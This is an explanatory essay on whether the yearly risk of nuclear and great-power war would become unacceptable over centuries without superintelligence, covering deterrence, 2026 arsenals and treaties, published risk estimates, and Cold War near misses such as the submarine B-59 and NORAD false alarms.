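# The risk of nuclear and great-power war over centuries, and whether ending it would take a superintelligence

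## What is the question, and what must a reader know first?

A great power is a state able to fight any other on roughly equal terms. Today's great powers include at least the United States, China and Russia, all of which have nuclear weapons. No two of them have fought a full-scale war since 1964, when China became the last of the three to test a nuclear bomb. Each still keeps forces for such a war. Estimates of the annual risk, the chance of a nuclear war in a given year, differ widely, but none is zero.

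A superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might be strong enough to keep the peace among states, or it might be a worse danger than the states themselves. If nobody ever builds one, because governments forbid it or it proves too hard, the great powers would live beside one another with their arsenals for centuries. Would the ongoing risk of war between them become unacceptable over that time? And could lesser AI that helps people inspect arsenals, check warnings and prepare negotiations lower the risk to an acceptable level?

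Whether a risk is "unacceptable" depends on which disaster one has in mind. In the largest expert survey, a nuclear catastrophe means nuclear weapons killing at least 10 million people. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Someone who cares mainly about extinction might tolerate a chance of 10 million deaths that would horrify other people. People who disagree about superintelligence are sometimes thinking of different disasters.

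### Risks that grow with time

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition ("state" here does not mean a country), and the total danger grows with the time spent there. In Bostrom's example, a soldier with his head above the parapet is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he stays there. A step risk comes from a transition, and people face it once. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, and running across twice as fast does not halve the danger.

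Bostrom treats nuclear war in a world of rival states as a state risk, which grows with the time spent in that world, and the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, which comes from the transition itself. If the step were the only danger, it would make sense to postpone it for as long as more preparation helped. But waiting also prolongs exposure to nuclear war, and much of the argument about whether a world without superintelligence is a safe place to stay depends on how large that risk is.

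The distinction has two limits. First, a state risk can change over time. The sniper may go home, or a second one may arrive, and nobody can say today what the yearly risk of nuclear war will be in 2300. Second, taking a step to escape a dangerous condition makes sense only if the step leads out of it. A great power's attempt to build a superintelligence before its rivals could start the war that people hoped it would prevent.

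### Deterrence and the half hour after an alert

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable retaliation. This works against a nuclear attack only if the victim can still hit back afterwards, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Submarines usually provide this capability, because an enemy cannot destroy them in a surprise attack without finding them. Missiles in fixed silos are more vulnerable because their positions are known. A single attacking missile can carry several warheads with separate targets and destroy the contents of up to ten silos, so leaders in a crisis may feel pressure to fire first rather than lose many of their best weapons (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

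Launch on warning is one response to that weakness. A state that adopts it prepares to fire its missiles after its sensors detect an attack but before the incoming warheads land. The United States and Russia have kept this option open for decades. A president may still decide to wait, but has very little time to decide.

Russian missiles fired at the American silos would take about thirty minutes to arrive. Within a minute or so of launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. Officers at the warning centre in Colorado then have a few minutes to judge whether the signal is real. They look for a second, independent kind of evidence, normally radar, but the radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cannot detect the missiles until they climb above the horizon. Meanwhile the military opens an emergency conference with the president, who may be asleep or in a car. A commander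 explains the situation and the prepared options. The president picks one and reads out a code to prove their identity, and the order goes to the launch crews. All of this must finish several minutes before the first warheads arrive, because the American missiles need time to leave their silos and get clear. That leaves perhaps ten minutes for the decision, and fewer if the attack comes from a submarine near the coast. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he had six minutes to decide.

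Requiring two kinds of sensor protects against a fault in one of them, but uses up some of those minutes. China appears to be building a similar system. Kristensen and Korda cite a US Defense Department assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. Ground-based radars can probably then corroborate it. China has also reaffirmed its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on warning is compatible with that pledge because it is intended as a reply to an attack, but if the warning were false, China would be striking first.

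A president who waited to see whether an apparent attack on American missile silos was real would avoid starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, and would still have an enormous force to retaliate with if the attack was real. Of roughly 1,770 American warheads deployed in January 2026, Kristensen and Korda place 400 on missiles in silos and about 970 on submarines, though not every submarine is at sea on a given day. But an attacker might also strike the capital and the nuclear command and control system (the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which a state detects attack and orders nuclear use), leaving weapons that nobody can order into action. That fear is hard to dismiss entirely, and it helps explain why the United States and Russia still keep so many warheads on high alert, nearly all of the world's 2,100 to 2,200.

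Nuclear war may start with a false alarm in peacetime, but it may also grow out of a conventional war because the two sides cannot tell which kind of weapon they are facing. Russia's Oreshnik missile can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and Russia has fired the conventional version at Ukraine. China, India, Pakistan and North Korea also have dual-use missiles. A state that sees such a missile coming cannot know which kind of warhead it carries. If a base that houses these missiles is bombed, the state that owns them may think the attacker has begun trying to destroy its nuclear weapons.

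### Tools, superintelligence and guarantors

Tool AI is AI built to do bounded tasks for people, without general autonomy or control of weapons. The definition depends mainly on what the system is allowed to do, and only loosely on how capable it is. A program that reads satellite photographs better than any human analyst is still a tool as long as it passes its findings to people who decide what to do about them, but it would stop being one if it were given authority to launch missiles.

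As far as outsiders can tell, the AI now in nuclear command and control mostly falls on the tool side of that line. Kristensen and Korda write that analysts' working assumption is that AI helps with maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, but not with launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. This is a reasonable guess more than a finding, because every nuclear-armed state is secretive about these systems.

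A world limited to tools would keep its rival armed states mainly because each tool belongs to somebody. American and Chinese inspection systems, for example, would each report to their own government. Better tools may help each government learn more about what the other is doing, and may help the two find terms that both prefer to an arms race, but they would not remove either side's missiles or its power to use them. A government that disarmed under such terms would still depend on its rival's good behaviour twenty or fifty years later.

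A guarantor would address that last difficulty. A guarantor is a third party able to detect and punish breaches of a peace agreement, whatever the parties later want. Courts and police do this for contracts inside a country, but great powers have no equivalent. The United Nations Security Council has the closest formal role, but the United States, China and Russia each hold a veto there, so the Council cannot act against any of them. Some people think a superintelligence could serve as the guarantor, and that rivals who face a commitment problem (they cannot credibly promise to keep a deal once power shifts) will never establish one by themselves.

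Still, armed rivalry is only the default, and governments have moved a long way from it before. The world had roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. Political leaders and diplomats achieved this reduction with the help of satellites and inspectors, and with essentially no AI. But the remaining arsenals are large enough for a catastrophe, and the process of reducing them has stopped.

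### The position in December 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda made the newest full count for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). All the figures are estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes stored warheads that a state could still use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

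| State | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The estimated usable stockpile grew by about 130 warheads in a year, partly because of a revised estimate for Russia. China is expanding fastest and may have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States by about 2030. Yet according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be only about a quarter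 of the present American or Russian stockpile. The small Chinese and Indian figures for deployed warheads are the least certain in the table, since both countries have traditionally stored warheads apart from their missiles and may only recently have begun to change that practice.

No treaty now limits these weapons. The last one, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed long-range weapons each (Drozdenko 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*). The deployed figures in the table are higher partly because the treaty counted each bomber as one weapon and left out short-range bombs. Russia had offered to keep observing the limits informally, but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the United States let the date pass without responding. The United States says a new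 agreement should include China. The expiry also ended official exchanges of data on deployed forces, so outside estimates now matter more and are harder to check.

The wider arms-control system is also in poor shape. In May 2026 the five-yearly conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. According to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, rebuilding the Cold War treaties is unlikely to work among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes in several regions. The research centre sees more promise in agreements about AI in the nuclear domain, where international concern about the technology has already produced modest cooperation.

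On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump held the first summit of the three countries, in Shenzhen, China. Russia's place there owed much to its arsenal, since its economy is, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), barely a tenth the size of China's. The joint declaration, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points. In the first three, the leaders promise to reform the United Nations, plan to produce more refined fuel, and warn international courts against abusing their jurisdiction. In the fourth, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and announce a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

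The declaration contains no limit on any weapon, no inspections and no timetable, and it does not mention Ukraine, Iran or Taiwan. Croucher (2026) observes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on it. The three countries repeated it with Britain and France in January 2022, 52 days before Russia invaded Ukraine. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls the Shenzhen text useful but "woefully insufficient". He notes that the 2022 version at least named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal, and that the same five states have held a formal nuclear dialogue since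 2010 with no tangible results on disarmament.

Kimball is probably right about the text, but there is a case for taking the meeting a little more seriously, because so little was happening before it. The United States broke off its strategic talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and it had not met with China on nuclear arms control since November 2023, apart from quiet conversations this year about alleged Chinese nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) also notes that Xi's published remarks at Shenzhen left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. An omission from one speech is weak evidence of a change in policy, and Trump's account suggests the policy has not changed. He told Fox News that morning that when he asks the Chinese to stop building,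 they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which would be more than half of the usable American stockpile.

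## How likely is a nuclear war in any one year?

Researchers cannot estimate the yearly risk of nuclear war from how often such wars have happened. The only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, came when only one country had nuclear weapons and so could not face nuclear retaliation. Some researchers instead break the path to war into a chain of events, estimate how likely each event is once the one before it has happened, and multiply the probabilities. Others ask knowledgeable people for a probability and report the median answer. Most of the resulting estimates fall between about 0.05% and 2% a year (1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50), though they do not all describe the same kind of war.

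### A chain of events that starts in Cuba

The earliest chain of this kind appears to be by Martin Hellman, an engineer, who first published it in 2008 and explained it to Stanford students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). To keep the calculation manageable, he considered only one way a war between the United States and Russia could start, a crisis over Cuba, and divided it into four steps.

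He began with events that could have set off such a crisis, and found three between 1960 and 2010. The United States placed missiles in Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan threatened in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and Washington later planned missile defences in eastern Europe. Three events in fifty years make 6% a year. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a full crisis, that of 1962, when the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles on Cuba and American generals pressed for an invasion. So he gave each such event a one-in-three chance of producing a major crisis. He then put the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in a crisis like that at 10% to 50%, and the chance that this use grows into full-scale war at 10% to 50% again. Multiplied out:

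6% × 1/3 = 2% a year for a major crisis

2% × (10% to 50%) = 0.2% to 1% a year for nuclear use

(0.2% to 1%) × (10% to 50%) = 0.02% to 0.5% a year for full-scale war

The result lies between one chance in 5,000 and one in 200 each year.

The 6% and the one-third amount to a single piece of evidence, because the number of triggering events cancels out when they are multiplied. If Hellman had counted six events instead of three, the yearly rate would have doubled to 12%, the share that led to a crisis would have halved to one in six, and the product would still be 2%. That figure depends only on one major Cuban crisis having happened in fifty years. He accepts that 1% or 4% would be just as arguable, but even that range is too narrow for the data. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate of something seen once in fifty years runs from about 0.05% to 11% a year.

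History provides no frequency for the step from crisis to nuclear use, so Hellman relied on estimates from people involved in the Cuban missile crisis. President Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought it was about 1%. Hellman set Bundy's figure aside because Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and gave little thought to the possibility that Soviet battlefield nuclear weapons were on the island, as they were. This is a good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic, but a weaker reason to trust Kennedy's estimate, since Kennedy did not know about the torpedoes either. Using Bundy's 1% instead of 10% to 50% lowers the estimated yearly risk of full-scale war to between 0.002% and 0.01%.

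The last step may instead make the estimate too low. Kennedy ordered the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone, which suggests that the war he had in mind was a full-scale nuclear one. If so, the final multiplication discounts the same danger twice, and the answer should be 0.2% to 1% a year. Hellman kept the step to avoid seeming alarmist.

He also calls his result a lower bound, since a war could start somewhere other than Cuba. Other places do add to the risk, but probably by less than "one road among many" suggests, because he picked Cuba knowing that the worst crisis of the period had happened there. The same exercise for Georgia, another possible flashpoint he mentions, would have no crisis like that of 1962 to count. He judges the risk from all causes together to be about 1% a year.

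### False alarms that look like an attack

A nuclear war could start with a dispute, such as one over Cuba, or with a false alarm caused by a faulty computer chip. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modelled only the second kind, in which the United States or Russia wrongly concludes that it is under attack and fires what its leaders believe is a counterattack. They left out deliberate attacks and launches without orders.

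They used a fault tree, a method engineers also use for nuclear power stations. The disaster goes at the top, with the failures that could produce it below, joined by "and" or "or". The analyst multiplies the probabilities of failures that must all happen, and adds the rates of failures when any one would be enough. An inadvertent war requires a false alarm, a failure to recognise it as false in time, and a leader who decides to fire.

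There are some real data on false alarms, though they are old. From 1977 to 1983, American operators held between 43 and 255 conferences a year about a possible sign of attack from a single sensor system. Each year, either none or two of the alarms reached the next level, at which a second kind of sensor seems to confirm the attack. No American alarm is known to have reached the highest level, which brings in the president. Russia seems to have reached the equivalent level once, in 1995, after its radars detected a Norwegian research rocket.

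Barrett and colleagues assumed that operators need less evidence to believe an alarm during a crisis. In calm times, two kinds of sensor must support the alarm, but in a crisis, one signal that nobody can explain before time runs out may be enough. They based the frequency of crises on Hellman's work, using a range from zero to 6% a year with 2% as the most likely value, and assumed that each crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days.

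The weakest input is the probability that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm, because no leader ever has. To estimate it, Barrett and colleagues started by treating every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updated on the cases in which nothing happened. After *n* such cases, this rule gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2). With a single known case, the Norwegian rocket, that would be one in three. A president or general secretary might well be far more reluctant than that, and the rule can't account for it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of their method are most obvious here.

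They ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from its range, and did so under two assumptions about calm periods.

| Assumption | Median yearly risk | Mean yearly risk | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might believe a false alarm at any time | 0.9% | 2% | 0.02% to 7% |
| Leaders would believe one only during a crisis | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% to 5% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority of runs produced very high risks. The ranges are so wide that the model is more useful for comparing causes and remedies than for estimating the overall risk. In the model, for example, ordinary false alarms were a far larger source of danger than terrorist attacks that resemble a missile strike. The median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% when both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because leaders had more time to decide.

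Barrett and colleagues also checked their result against history. The 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war from 1975 to 2012 are enough to reject a yearly risk above 8% with 95% confidence. Extending the same test to 2026 lowers that limit only to about 6%. Their estimates are well below both limits, but almost any other estimate would be too. They also note that their 0.9% is close to Hellman's 1%, but the agreement means little because they took the frequency of crises from him, and his figure covers every cause of nuclear war while theirs covers only inadvertent war.

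Some of the model's inputs may no longer be accurate. The American warning command has not released figures on false alarms since the mid-1980s, and the model treats the Russian system as a copy of the American one. The assumed rate of crises is based mostly on the Cold War. In 2013 it seemed likely to be too high, but that is much less clear after the invasion of Ukraine.

### What experts and forecasters expect

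The alternative is to skip the chain and ask people for the final number. The largest attempt so far is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts on nuclear weapons policy and 41 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments on world events) for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The typical participant spent nine hours on this survey and a second one about policies.

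| Group | Median | Middle half of answers | Median as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 experts | 5% | 1% to 18.5% | 0.24% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% | 0.5% |

Each yearly rate is the constant annual risk that would produce the corresponding forecast over 21 years. If *p* is the forecast, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/21), so a forecast of 5% gives 0.24% a year. The spread within each group matters as much as the gap between the groups. A quarter of the experts gave 18.5% or more, equivalent to nearly 1% a year or higher, and another quarter gave 1% or less, no higher than the typical superforecaster's forecast.

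Participants with high forecasts pointed to open conflict involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. Those with low forecasts replied that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, that leaders want to survive, and that killing 10 million people would probably require attacks on several major cities.

Williams and colleagues also asked experts which pair of adversaries would be the main cause if a catastrophe happened. Experts could choose a pair to specialise in, and those who did usually rated that pair as somewhat more dangerous than the other experts did.

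| Adversaries | Median share of the risk, specialists in the pair | Median share, other experts |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25% | 20% |
| Korean Peninsula | 28% | 20% |
| India and Pakistan | 15% | 15% |
| China and the United States | 15% | 10% |

In these answers, the two pairs in which both sides are great powers account for only about a third of the risk, though medians do not add up exactly. A third of the experts' 0.24% is a little under 0.1% a year for a catastrophic nuclear war between great powers. A lasting peace among the United States, China and Russia would therefore leave much of the forecast risk in place, although a war in Korea could draw in two of them.

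The sample's most serious gap is that very few of the experts came from eastern Europe or East Asia, so hardly any had direct experience of Russian, Chinese or Korean institutions. A quarter were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan. The survey was in English only, and most of the experts worked at universities and think tanks. A third of all participants gave at least one answer that contradicted their other answers, and the researchers dropped those answers.

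The survey also asked everyone to guess the median expert's forecast. The third of experts whose guesses were least accurate had a median forecast of 25%, against 2% for the most accurate third. This might make a reader trust the high forecasts less, but people tend to assume that others think as they do, so an expert with an unusual view would probably guess badly even if that view were right.

### Older and newer forecasts

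In 2022 Karger and others had already run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of several global disasters and tried to change one another's minds. After Russia invaded Ukraine that year, the forecasting platform Metaculus hired a team of its best forecasters. According to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, they put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, and thought this was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War.

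The newest systematic forecast covers only the United States and China. *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Hu, Kamel and Story, 2025) combined expert judgements from two workshops and estimated a 1.3% chance of a nuclear exchange between the two countries by 2030, or roughly 0.25% a year. The estimate for 2030 is 3.4% if the United States stations nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific and 1.1% if it does not.

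It is odd how little a war over Taiwan changes this forecast. The experts gave an 11% chance of a large Chinese military operation against Taiwan by 2030, but if China attacked and took control of the island, the chance of a nuclear exchange would rise only from 1.3% to 2%. They thought that in this case the United States would have a 38% chance of deploying nuclear weapons to the region. The chance of an exchange is 3.4% with that deployment and 1.1% without it, which gives a weighted average of 2%. In the model, then, a war over Taiwan raises the danger only by making the deployment more likely, and the fighting itself seems to add nothing. The experts whom Williams and colleagues surveyed, who were free to reason as they liked, thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would more than double the risk of a catastrophe.

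This table sets the forecasts side by side. The figures for the earlier surveys and the tournament are those that Williams and colleagues collected.

| Forecast | Who answered | Event | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey for *Expert Political Judgment*, 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| Lugar survey, 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
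| Project for Study of the 21st Century, 2015 | 50 security experts | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 5% to 6.8% | 0.2% to 0.45% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 12 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons reduce the world's population by at least 10% by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Metaculus, 2022 | Professional forecasters | Full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 | 0.35% | 0.35% |
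| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | Workshop experts | US–China nuclear exchange by 2030 | 1.3% | About 0.25% |

The 2015 poll has a range because Williams and colleagues report its result as 5% over 25 years in one place and as 6.8% by 2030 in another.

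Other recent figures add little. A later article by the same team reports the 2024 survey, and its summary in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* gives the same medians. The Nobel laureate physicist David Gross suggested about 2% a year in an interview but called the number crude, according to Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*.

### Why the estimates differ

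Much of the variation arises because the estimates cover different events. The Lugar survey, named after the American senator who commissioned it, has the highest yearly rate in the table, but it asked about any nuclear attack, and 79% of its respondents expected terrorists to carry it out. A terrorist bomb in one city would be very different from a war between Russia and NATO. No such attack happened in the ten years that followed, but that does not refute a forecast of 20%.

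Definitions don't explain all the differences between estimates. A war that reduces the world's population by a tenth would kill about 800 million people, so it must be less likely than one that kills 10 million. Yet superforecasters in 2022 gave the larger disaster a probability of about 0.06% a year, and those in 2024 gave the smaller one 0.05%. These were separate groups answering two years apart, so each may have been consistent, and the difference between 0.05% and 0.06% is too small to be meaningful.

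The danger also changes over time, which a yearly average doesn't show. The experts in the 2024 survey gave a 5% chance of fighting between Russia and the United States that kills at least 500 people by 2030. If that happened, the median expert would triple their forecast of catastrophe. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, about half the risk occurs during crises that last a few weeks and happen perhaps once in fifty years. A figure such as 0.24% is an average over many fairly quiet years and a few much more dangerous ones.

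No one can yet say which forecasters are right. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within one to six months, and it is unknown whether their skill extends to 2045. The historical record cannot settle the question either. The chance of getting through the past 80 years without a catastrophe was 96% if the true risk was 0.05% a year, about 82% if it was 0.24%, and 45% if it was 1%. The absence of a catastrophe is therefore expected at the two lower rates and not very surprising at the highest.

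*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025), a pilot study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, looked directly at how far specialists disagree. Its three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, each had 12 to 14 participants, including nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Participants read short accounts of imaginary crises in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. They then estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from each threshold to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state.

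In one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates of the probability of an attack on an American state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis started again every second, the average wait for an all-out nuclear war would be eleven seconds by one participant's estimates and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Multiplying probabilities explains part of this. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets an overall chance of one in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% gets one in 10 billion. A tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a hundred-thousandfold disagreement about the outcome. Any estimate built from a chain of events has this weakness, including Hellman's, whose range is narrow partly because one person chose all the inputs.

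But the participants also had incompatible views of how a war would unfold. On average, each participant's estimates implied a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out war would follow one particular escalation route, and participants disagreed about which route was most likely, with at least five favoured in every scenario. In about two-thirds of cases, they thought a nuclear war was more likely to stop than continue after the adversary's first use, which gives some support to Hellman's decision to treat full-scale war as a further, uncertain step. Kwong and colleagues found no relation between participants' fields and how likely they thought escalation was, whereas experts in the 2024 survey put the risk five times as high as superforecasters did.

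### Whether to put a number on it at all

Many people who study nuclear weapons object to these figures. They argue that a probability needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory, and nuclear war has neither. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019) treats both the likelihood and the consequences of nuclear war as highly uncertain. On this view, a median of 5% is falsely precise because it makes a hundred guesses look like a measurement, and people who repeat it will leave out how widely the guesses varied. The Carnegie results make this objection hard to dismiss.

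People who favour numerical estimates reply that officials judge the odds anyway, and do it less well when they use words instead of numbers. Williams and colleagues write that in 1961 the American military chiefs thought an invasion of Cuba by exiles had a 30% chance of success. They told Kennedy it had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were good. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, was a disaster. In 2018, researchers asked people what probability "a real possibility" meant, and the answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

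Policy also depends on how large the risk is, even when everybody agrees on what would raise or lower it. A commentary on Metaculus gives the example of Western weapons for a Ukrainian attempt to recapture Crimea. Somebody who puts the chance of a Russian nuclear response at 0.01% can reasonably send them, while somebody who puts it at 10% can reasonably refuse. A similar case arose in autumn 2022, when, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Kwong and colleagues cite this estimate, and the diplomatic campaign that seems to have followed, as evidence that such estimates already influence governments.

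They also defend forecasting by arguing that the enormous spread in estimates comes mainly from real disagreement about escalation, which would exist even if nobody wrote any numbers down. They advise forecasters to give at most one significant figure, or only the nearest power of ten, and to publish the range of individual answers with the median.

For a nuclear catastrophe, any estimate from about 0.05% to 1% a year is defensible on present evidence, and nobody has good grounds for choosing a point inside that range with confidence. A yearly risk of 10% is nearly impossible to reconcile with the past 80 years, because the chance of avoiding such a war for that long would be about one in 5,000. A risk of one in a million would require near-certainty that deterrence holds in every crisis, which is difficult to believe when President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis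 at one in three or worse.

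## How close did past near misses come to nuclear war?

A near miss is an incident that might have led to nuclear use but did not. Kennedy's 1962 estimate of the chance of war was a guess made during a near miss, and he did not know about the Soviet submarine captain who may have come closest to firing. Historians now agree on much of what happened in the famous cases, but they disagree about what would have followed if one officer had been less patient or one radar had been out of order.

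### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola coast for Cuba carrying nuclear torpedoes. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) write in *Too Close for Comfort*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, that each submarine carried three. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington group that collects declassified documents, says each carried only one, and a Soviet planning report from that September supports the lower number.

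By 27 October American destroyers had found one of the submarines, B-59, and were dropping practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signal, but nobody had told the submarine commanders. B-59 had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and its batteries were running out. Its captain, Valentin Savitsky, did not know whether a war had started.

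The witnesses disagree about the next few hours. In an account printed in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team, recalled that while the submarine was submerged, Savitsky shouted that they would blast the Americans even if they died for it. Orlov said Savitsky then calmed down, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

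Arkhipov spoke about the incident in public only once, in 1997, and he said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with searchlights on, firing their cannon past the boat. Arkhipov said that Savitsky, dazzled, could have ordered an emergency dive, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or past it. According to Lewis and colleagues, coming under fire on the surface was one of the conditions under which a captain could use his nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov did not say that Savitsky gave any such order, and he did not mention his own part.

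Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told the Archive's researcher in 2012 that Savitsky did call for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get down quickly. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. The historian Plokhy gives much the same account, in which the signals officer and his searchlight got stuck in the hatch.

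In the popular version, which the magazine Nautilus repeats, the other two senior officers wanted to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. This version spread after a 2002 conference in Havana, where the Archive's director said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* reported. There is little evidence that the officers voted. Orlov described the political officer as someone Savitsky consulted before calming down, but neither Orlov nor Ketov was on the tower, and Savitsky died before anyone could ask him in public. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) cites an interview in which the submarine's communications officer credited Arkhipov with calming the captain but said that the crew never came close to firing on purpose. He thought an accident was the greater danger.

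Even an order to prepare the torpedo may not have shown an intent to fire it. On B-130, another submarine in the group, Captain Nikolai Shumkov had torpedoes readied mainly because he feared that his political officer would report him for reluctance. Still, in Ketov's account, a frightened captain gave the order, and a blocked stairway and one calm colleague stopped it, without the help of any rule or device that either government had designed.

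### False alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 a technician at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, loaded a training tape into a computer in live use. Screens in several command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers then checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected anything, and called off the alert within minutes.

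Seven months later, on 3 June 1980, a computer chip failed in the equipment that passed NORAD's data to other headquarters. The equipment constantly sent test messages with the number of incoming missiles set to zero, and the faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles and then hundreds, and bomber crews prepared to take off. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, and NORAD's sensors again showed no missiles.

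In both cases the fault was in the computers between the sensors and the officers on duty, so the officers could check the alarm by asking the sensor crews. Neither alarm reached the president. Either one could have led to war only if the officers had ignored empty radar screens and a president had then ordered an attack based on their warning.

That check is weaker in a crisis. On 28 October 1962, the day after the B-59 incident, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile would hit Florida shortly after nine in the morning. A satellite had come over the horizon while they were running a test tape. The facility that should have told them about the satellite had been given other work because of the crisis, so they learned the alarm was false only when nothing exploded.

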